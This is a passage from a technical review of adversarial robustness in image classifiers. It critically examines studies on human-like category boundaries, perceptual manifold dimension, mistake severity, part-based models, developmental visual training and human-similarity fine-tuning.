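They probably did better because many of a network's mistakes are specific to it. A search for pictures that Swin-L confidently labels "lion" and ResNet-101 confidently labels "race car" will exploit the peculiarities of those two networks. ConvNeXt-L was not used in the search, so it mislabels the pictures only if it shares the fault. A network can therefore look better than it is if researchers test it only on images made to fool other networks.

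People had the same advantage as the networks in this second test, because nobody can run such a search on a human brain. Individual people may have peculiar weaknesses that such a search would reveal. The fair comparison is therefore between people and networks for which the pictures were not optimised.

Reznik and colleagues made this comparison with 17 more robust networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The networks matched individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, ranging from 60.7% to 73.2%, while participants matched each other 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so they don't share a machine-like boundary of their own.

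Across the 17 networks, neither accuracy under attack nor accuracy on clean images correlated significantly with agreement with people. But all 17 were robust, with AutoAttack accuracies between 38.8% and 61.4%, and the study included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries closer to people's. The digit experiments suggest that adversarial training can help, as does the finding by Gaziv and colleagues that perturbations from a robust network change what people see. Reznik and colleagues accept that robust networks share some sensitivities with people, but their evidence shows that the two can still disagree greatly on images further from natural ones.

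### The set of images a network accepts

Controversial stimuli sample the disagreements between particular models. Salvatore and colleagues instead tried to measure everything a network would accept as an example of a class. They define the perceptual manifold of class c as the set of all images to which the network assigns the class with high confidence, usually above 90%:

PM = { x in [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

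Here D is the number of pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To sample from the set, they start with random noise and follow the gradient of log p(c | x) until the confidence passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times for each class and network.

They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. The variance of the samples along each of their main directions is λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio is

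d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Suppose images had only three pixel values. If the samples vary equally in all three directions, with variances 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3² / 3 = 3. If they lie on a flat sheet, with variances 1, 1 and 0, it is 2² / 2 = 2. If they form a slightly thickened line, with variances 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.2² / 1.02, or about 1.4.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. It was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs. CLIP's ratio was over 135,000, and it was no lower for "a photo of a bedroom" than for a string of random letters.

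Most of the samples look like noise to people, even when they come from fairly robust networks. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable in any class, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Only more robust networks produced recognisable pictures, and only in a few classes. One with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another with 60% produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of around 300.

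### Why a larger set should be closer

Salvatore and colleagues use these measurements to explain adversarial examples. A random point in a room is usually closer to the floor, which has two dimensions, than to a wire, which has one. Similarly, if the set of images a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction of image space, every picture of a dog should lie close to that set, and an attacker should need only a small change to make the network label the picture "cat".

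They made this argument exact for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a random centre. The average squared distance from a random image to the set is roughly

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random images are D/6 apart in squared distance. Moving within the set can close the gap along its d directions, but not along the other D − d. In a simulation with CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, the squared distance was about 500 for sets with few dimensions and about 50 for sets that filled all of them.

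If this account is right, networks with smaller sets should be more robust, and random images should lie further from those sets. Both relations held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks and in a smaller group of ImageNet networks, although none of the networks had been trained to reduce the sets' dimension.

The formula explains the fragility of ordinary networks better than the remaining weakness of robust ones. Whatever the radius, it gives a squared distance between 470 and 512 for d = 250, and between 510 and 512 for d = 10. By this formula, a network that shrank its sets from 250 dimensions to the 10 of natural photographs would increase the squared distance by at most about 9%. Yet the most robust networks still fail on more than a quarter of images under attacks of 8/255, which allow a squared distance of only about 3. An attacker needs only an image for which "dog" is no longer the top answer,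 not one that the network labels "cat" with 90% confidence. The dimension of the high-confidence set is a poor guide to how close the nearest image that fools the network is.

### From correlation to necessity

Salvatore and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that networks can't become fully robust unless the dimension of their sets falls to the human level. The imaginary classifier that labels everything "cow" except natural photographs and the images close to them is a counterexample in principle, because its "cow" set fills almost all of image space, yet no permitted attack succeeds. Real networks may be unable to learn such a patchwork, but that is a claim about how networks learn, which a correlation across 18 trained networks can't establish. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other. The network with 43% robust accuracy also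 shows that a network can be considerably robust even when its sets have well over 1,000 dimensions.

Part of the correlation may come from the way the researchers took their samples. Each one starts as random noise. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still almost pure noise, and a million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about

3,072 / (1 + 3,072 / 1,000,000) ≈ 3,063

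The figure of 3,060 for an ordinary network is therefore about what one would get if the search hardly moved. This means that a small change to almost any noise is enough for the network to classify it confidently as a horse. It also means that the dimension and the distance both depend on how far the search had to go, so the correlation between them is partly a result of the method.

The confidence threshold may also contribute. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on test photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often above 95%. A threshold of 90% therefore selects more extreme images for a robust network and excludes many real photographs of the class. For CLIP, the researchers required a similarity of 0.6 between image and text, although a real photograph of a cat typically reaches only about 0.3 with a simple description.

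Two of the same researchers had earlier found the opposite relation. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used random slices through image space to measure the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a class. Two flat sheets in a room will almost always meet if extended far enough, but two wires will usually miss each other. Similarly, the more dimensions the set has, the fewer a slice needs to hit it. If image space has D dimensions and a search begins to find images in the set only when the slices have d dimensions, the set has about D − d dimensions.

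By this measure, CIFAR-10 networks whose sets had more dimensions were more robust to noise and to 15 types of corruption. Wider networks and networks trained on more data also had higher-dimensional sets. However, averaging the predictions of several networks improved performance but lowered the dimension. Fort and colleagues didn't attack the networks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But they show that whether lower dimension means more robustness depends on how researchers measure dimension and which kind of robustness they mean.

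The comparison with people also has a gap, because the figure of 10 describes only the photographs of a class in CIFAR-10. People also recognise a horse in a drawing, a cartoon, a photographic negative or a grainy picture. Strictly speaking, the set of images they accept extends in all 3,072 directions, because they still see a horse after a small enough change to any pixel.

But graininess alone wouldn't close the gap. Even if people still recognised the photographs with random noise making up half of the total variance, the participation ratio would rise only from 10 to about 40. Nobody has measured how much drawings and other unusual pictures would add. People don't see horses in television static, so the human set must be much smaller than an ordinary network's. It is less certain that the human set is also much smaller than a robust network's, which has 250 dimensions.

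### How far off the mistakes are

Where a classifier draws its category boundaries also determines which wrong answer it gives for an image. A person who misidentifies a blurry cow will probably say "horse" rather than "teapot". If robust networks had more human-like categories, they should also tend to mistake objects for similar ones.

Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, found instead that an adversarially trained network's mistakes were considerably further from the right answer than an ordinary network's. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into 20 broader groups, and looked only at the images each network got wrong. They measured how often the wrong answer belonged to the right group and how close it was to the right answer in WordNet. The difference appeared on both measures, for clean images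 and strongly perturbed ones.

The results were more mixed on corrupted images. Abreu and colleagues compared the two networks with a third, which they had trained to confuse related classes rather than unrelated ones. Under mild corruption, the ordinary network made the mildest mistakes for 11 of 19 corruption types. Under the most severe corruption, it did so for only 4 types, while the adversarially trained network did so for 6.

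They suggest that the invisible, non-robust features may carry information about which classes are related. A network that can't use them would then have less information about similarities such as that between maples and oaks. A simpler explanation is that adversarial training makes networks less accurate. An ordinary network may mostly fail on hard images, where it confuses similar classes, while a less accurate network also fails on easier images, where its answers can be less closely related to the correct class.

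An earlier study can't separate these explanations either. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) trained networks to distinguish 1,010 species of animals, plants and other organisms. They scored each mistake by how many levels up the tree of life the correct and predicted species first share a group. When they doubled the attack limit in training from 4/255 to 8/255, the average mistake on clean images grew from 3.21 to 3.76 levels, but accuracy also fell, from 31.4% to 19.7%.

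More recently, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the boundaries directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, starting from 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they found the nearest boundary, then the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. For eight of the ten classes, all except birds and ships, it also made the mix of classes across the boundaries more even. For pictures of deer, a few classes accounted for most of the neighbouring regions in an ordinary network, while the mix was more varied in a robust one. Lower accuracy is a less likely explanation for the more even mix, since all the starting images were correctly classified. But the mix is only indirect evidence that the neighbouring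 classes are less related to the original, because Paiton and colleagues measured the variety of those classes and not their similarity to it.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under attack still confused similar CIFAR-10 classes most often. This is compatible with the other results, because a robust network can confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks and still do so less consistently than an ordinary network.

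None of these studies compared the networks' mistakes with people's. They relied instead on WordNet, the tree of life or the dataset's own groups, which don't always match what things look like. CIFAR-100, for example, groups dolphins with beavers as aquatic mammals and puts sharks with the fish, so mistaking a dolphin for a shark counts as a worse error than mistaking it for a beaver.

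## Training models to use the evidence people use

Adversarial training doesn't give networks human category boundaries, but networks that learn to use human evidence might still be harder to fool. Researchers can test this by changing the evidence a network uses and comparing its robustness with that of an otherwise similar control. A method that makes an ordinarily trained network robust supports the causal claim much more strongly than one that adds a point of robustness to a network already trained on attacked images.

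### Recognising the parts before the object

One way to change the evidence a classifier uses is to make it find an object's parts before it classifies the object. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) built such a classifier in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*. A first network, the segmenter, assigns every pixel to a part, such as a quadruped's head or tail, or to the background. A tiny second network then classifies the object using only the resulting map of parts.

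In one version, the second network receives the map shrunk to a grid of 4 by 4 cells. In another, it receives five numbers for each part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre, and its spread in each direction. Neither input can carry much information about faint patterns in an animal's coat. But the segmenter receives the whole photograph, so such patterns could still affect which regions it labels as a head.

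Both networks train together on a combined loss:

L = (1 − c) · L_class + c · L_parts

The first term penalises wrong class names, the second penalises wrongly labelled pixels, and c sets the balance between them. In adversarial training, the attacker alters each image to raise L_class, and the networks learn both tasks from the altered images.

The researchers used three image collections with part labels. The table shows results for one of them, Part-ImageNet, which has about 24,000 photographs in 11 broad classes such as "quadruped" and "reptile". The part model is the 4 by 4 version, the control is a ResNet-50 of nearly the same size, and the attack limit is 8/255. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training, has a setting that balances robustness against ordinary accuracy, and here the researchers set it to keep ordinary accuracy above 90%.

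| Model | Training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Part model | ordinary | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model | adversarial | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| Part model | TRADES | 90.9% | 19.8% |

Without adversarial training (training on attacked images), recognising parts gave no protection at this limit, but training for aligned gradients gave considerable robustness. With adversarial training, the part model was 11 points more accurate on clean photographs than the comparison model, and slightly more robust. When both models had a clean accuracy of about 91%, the part model classified attacked images correctly more than twice as often.

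The ordinary part model probably fails because an attacker can fool the segmenter. People can understand the segmenter's output, but that output is no harder to attack than the network that computes it. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the segmenters of ordinarily trained part models, fewer than 10% of pixels kept the right label. After adversarial training, more than 60% did. Even then, successful attacks mostly left the outlines of the parts in place and changed which class of object they seemed to belong to, so that a dog's head, for example, was labeled as a different animal's head.

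### What the part labels add

The part model differs from ResNet-50 in both its architecture and its labels. To separate their effects, the researchers trained the same part model without part labels by removing L_parts. Its accuracy was 76.9% on clean photographs and 39.6% under attack. Adding the labels raised clean accuracy to 85.6% but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged at 39.4%. The small gain in robustness over ResNet-50 therefore came from the architecture.

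That split partly results from how the researchers picked their models. They tried several values of c and reported a model whose robust accuracy was comparable to ResNet-50's, so most of the benefit had to appear in clean accuracy. The TRADES results show that the benefit can also appear as robustness, but there is no version of that comparison without part labels.

Precise part labels also mattered less than one might expect. The best model trained with outlines of whole objects instead of parts reached 83.5% accuracy on clean photographs and 39.2% under attack. A part model trained with only a point marking the centre of each part reached 82.6% and 39.7%. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the network the object's rough location.

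Without adversarial training, part labels did improve accuracy on images changed in ways that weren't designed to fool the model. Averaged over ten training runs, the part model was more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images (85.5% vs. 82.3%), objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes (65.1% vs. 58.6%), and images with altered textures (44.7% vs. 40.6%). It was only about one percentage point more accurate on clean images, so higher ordinary accuracy doesn't explain all of these gains.

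### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A new training method can look better than its control just because the attack works badly on it. The simplest cause is a weak attack. One of the adversarially trained part models kept 45.4% accuracy under a fairly thorough gradient attack with 100 steps and five restarts, but 39.4% under AutoAttack. That six-point difference is more than three times the model's lead over ResNet-50.

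The other common cause is gradient masking, and defences based on shape are prone to it. Suppose a classifier first turns each photograph into an edge map, so that it can't use texture. It marks an edge wherever two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 0.100, on a scale from 0 to 1:

e(d) = 1 if d > 0.100, and 0 otherwise

At one point on a cow's back, the difference d is 0.102. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, can erase the edge by moving the two pixels towards each other, which reduces d to about 0.071. But the slope of e is zero on both sides of the threshold, so a gradient-based attack has no gradient to follow towards this change. The classifier looks robust until someone replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve when computing gradients, much as evaluators did with MeanSparse.

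Edge maps can therefore appear to protect a classifier without doing so, and training on them hadn't helped against corruptions either.

The seven models that Hoak and colleagues had to leave out illustrate the problem. These models, called VOne networks, begin with a block that simulates V1, the first visual area of the brain's cortex. The 2020 study that introduced them reported better resistance to gradient-based attacks and corruptions, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But AutoAttack failed to run on them, which Hoak and colleagues attributed to altered or masked gradients. This failure leaves the reported gain unconfirmed, though it doesn't prove that the models are fragile. It also means that Hoak and colleagues' study of human-like vision lacks a family of models built to resemble the visual system.

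A similar doubt applies to ROCK, an earlier part-based classifier. Its last step uses a set of rules to judge the detected parts and has no usable gradient. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had helped develop ROCK, warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that this may have inflated its measured robustness.

Sitawarin and colleagues checked their models for gradient masking. Every step in their classifiers has a usable gradient. When they raised the attack limit from 8/255 to 16, 24 and 32/255, the part model's accuracy fell from 39.4% to 13.6%, 3.5% and 1.1%, as it should if the attack works. RayS, an attack that uses only the model's final answers, was much weaker and left accuracy at 71.0%. If the gradients were misleading, RayS would probably have done better than the other attacks. Attacks that first fooled the segmenter and then the whole model didn't beat AutoAttack either, so the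 gains from part models are probably real.

### A visual diet modelled on childhood

Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature, whereas an ordinary network trains on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They trained networks on images that were degraded at first and gradually improved, following a schedule based on published measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. The networks never trained on attacked images, and all tests used full-resolution images.

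The schedule has three parts. For acuity, it blurs each image with a Gaussian filter of width

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · a)

where w is the width of the image in pixels and a is visual acuity, with normal adult vision (20/20) equal to 1. For an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 means a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal vision means a blur of only 0.3.

For contrast sensitivity, the schedule splits the image into striped patterns of different frequencies and deletes those whose power is below a threshold:

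T = β · (1 − C) · P_max

P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at the simulated age on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how strict the threshold is at birth. A further factor can lower the threshold later in training. In the main version β is 0.0001, so when C is close to zero, a pattern is kept only if its power is at least one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's. Unlike blur, which removes fine detail regardless of its strength, the threshold removes weak patterns at any scale, so it tends to keep an object's main contours while removing some of its surface detail.

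For colour, the schedule mixes a grey version of the image with the original:

I = (1 − S) · I_grey + S · I_colour

where S rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. Training takes 300 passes through the images. In the strongest version each pass stands for one month of life, so the whole of training covers 25 years. Milder versions advance by two or four months per pass and also use different contrast settings.

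The main experiments compare ResNet-50s trained with and without the schedule. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, the model trained without the schedule had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest schedule raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A middle version reached a shape bias of 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the strongest reached a shape bias of 90%, close to the human range. The shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 object categories, so they aren't exactly comparable with scores that pool all the images.

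Contrast mattered most. A network trained with only the contrast part of the schedule had a shape bias of 73%, and one trained with only the acuity part had 41%, compared with 85% for all three parts together. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference between contrast and acuity is large. This result goes against earlier work on infant-like training, which had concentrated on blur.

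When Lu and colleagues shuffled the schedule, so that the network saw the same range of degradations at random times, shape bias was lower than with the natural order. Variety therefore doesn't fully explain the higher shape bias, although it had turned out to be the main source of the benefit from stylised images. The comparison doesn't settle whether variety alone explains any gain in robustness.

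The strongest version also did well on a test in which the layout of a scene forms a hidden shape, such as a teapot made of buildings. It identified the shape 36.2% of the time, against 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images. People often find these shapes by squinting, so a network that relies less on fine detail may have an advantage even if it has learned no more about shapes.

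### How robust the diet makes a network

Lu and colleagues tested the networks on images degraded in 16 ways, each at five strengths. At the highest strengths, the network trained on the middle schedule was about twice as accurate as the control under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with defects such as pixelation. Familiarity with blurred images could explain the gain on blur, but the schedule contains no noise or snow.

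The evidence on attacks is much weaker. Under projected gradient descent, accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the control. The attack limit was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.26/255, a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file usually erases changes this small, because it rounds each value to a whole number. A limit of 4/255 allows all the same changes and larger ones, so accuracy at that limit can't exceed 39% and is probably far lower. The tests didn't include AutoAttack.

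The researchers also compared their method with adversarial training at limits of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The adversarially trained networks resisted gradient-based attacks well. The network trained on the developmental schedule did better on most natural degradations, though not on JPEG compression, and was about twice as accurate under heavy impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white. It also needed less than a quarter of the computing time.

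Lu and colleagues call their method a competitive alternative to adversarial training, partly because it did better against what they class as black-box attacks. Those attacks add random noise and, unlike Square Attack, don't exploit a particular network's weaknesses, so the results belong with the corruption tests. The claim is well supported for corruption robustness, but there is no good evidence yet that it holds against an attacker who may alter images up to the standard limits.

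Robustness mostly increased with the strength of the schedule, as shape bias did, and contrast was the main contributor to both. Shape bias may explain the gains in robustness. However, a network that has learned to do without weak patterns may be less affected by small disturbances for that reason alone, with shape bias as a side effect. Loss of fine detail is unlikely to explain the gains by itself, since training with blur alone did little against noise or bad weather. Researchers could test the remaining explanations by finding a second training method that produces the same shape bias without removing weak patterns, then comparing the two networks' robustness.

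### Where people look and what they find alike

Human judgements can also guide training directly. Training on the ClickMe maps brings a network's heat maps closer to people's, but a closer match doesn't by itself show that the network is harder to fool. The part-label experiments also suggest some caution, because outlines of whole objects improved the part model's ordinary accuracy but not its robust accuracy, even though they too guide where a network looks.

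Models can also be trained on people's judgements of which objects are alike. In an odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one that belongs least with the other two. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used such choices in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They applied a linear transformation to the embeddings of a large image encoder, adjusting it until the encoder's choices resembled people's. The encoder then agreed with human answers 61.7% of the time. The highest achievable rate is about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another.

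The adjusted encoder served as a teacher. It judged large numbers of triplets from ImageNet, and the researchers fine-tuned other models to reproduce its judgements, including its uncertainty. If S_ij is the similarity between pictures i and j, the probability that they form the closest pair in a triplet is, apart from a scaling constant,

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

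Training a model to use the evidence people use changes how it groups objects. One ordinary transformer had placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed them closer to other animals.

To measure the effect on classification, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings before and after the fine-tuning. Accuracy improved on all four tests in which the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same class. In such a test, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. On ImageNet-A, the difficult natural photographs, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved for 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset.

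When the work appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the method improves robustness, which in these tests means accuracy on unfamiliar photographs. Nobody altered the images to fool the models, so the results don't show whether human similarity judgements help against an attacker. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since the training teaches a model that a cow resembles a horse more than a teapot, but not which pixels should count as evidence of a cow. The fine-tuned models also learned from a larger encoder, whose general quality may explain some of the improvement. A better control is a model trained in the same way by the same teacher before the teacher was adjusted to human judgements.

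### Small gains on top of adversarial training

Part-ImageNet covers only a small fraction of ImageNet, so Li and colleagues extended the part labels to all 1,000 classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling 100 photographs per class. A segmentation network trained on these photographs then labelled the rest of the training set.

Their classifier is an ordinary ResNet-50. During training, small extra layers try to predict the object's parts from the network's internal responses at three levels of detail, and the researchers discard these layers afterwards. All the networks in the table had adversarial training at 4/255 with the same recipe, and the results under attack all come from AutoAttack.

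| Extra labels | No attack | ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | ℓ2 limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
| Object outlines | 67.5% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| Parts | 67.8% | 39.1% | 24.3% |

Part labels raised accuracy by one point under the ℓ∞ attack used in training and by 2.7 points under an ℓ2 attack not used in training. With 10,000 test images, each figure for the ℓ∞ attack has a sampling error of about one point in either direction. The gain is probably real, since accuracy also rose under the other attacks tried, but it is small. Improving the training recipe helped more. The best earlier ResNet-50 in the comparison reached 36.6%, and the new recipe reached 38.1% without part labels.

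Average accuracy on corrupted images also rose, from 34.9% to 36.4%. But the part labels may not have changed much about the evidence the network used. Without adversarial training, they raised error consistency with people only from 0.195 to 0.204, while adversarial training alone raised it to 0.252. The small effect on robustness could therefore mean that human-like evidence helps little, or that the labels did little to make the network rely on it.

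A 2026 method with a promising name works without any human data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Alignment* that adversarial training loses accuracy because a network's internal responses no longer correspond properly to its input. In their ideal, a perturbation Δ should change the response h of every layer in proportion to its size, as long as the label stays the same:

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · [h(x + Δ) − h(x)], for every μ between 0 and 1

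Their method, RAAT, approaches this in two ways. It uses weaker attacks on training images that already lie close to a class boundary, because the researchers found that stronger ones cost accuracy there without adding robustness. It also takes two altered copies of a photograph, a and b, attacks both to get a′ and b′, and trains the network so that

f(λa′ + (1 − λ)b′) ≈ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

The prediction for a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked copies. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that also trains for consistent predictions, RAAT++ is RAAT with a more elaborate loss, and C&W is a single gradient-based attack.

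| Training | No attack | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 48.51% | 46.74% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 49.37% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 51.07% | 47.94% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% | 51.64% | 47.50% |

RAAT++ leads Cons-AT by more than two points under C&W but is slightly behind under AutoAttack. Across three datasets and two architectures, the better of the two new versions beat the best of four existing methods by 0.2 to 1.1 points under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues also improved clean accuracy slightly in some of these settings, so their method eases the trade-off a little.

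Here, however, "alignment" means a relation between a network's input and its internal responses, and it does not depend on people's judgements. Every linear classifier satisfies the definition exactly, including the one that averaged 900 weak features and fell to 0.1% accuracy under attack. A network that recognised every cow by the grass around it could satisfy the definition just as well.
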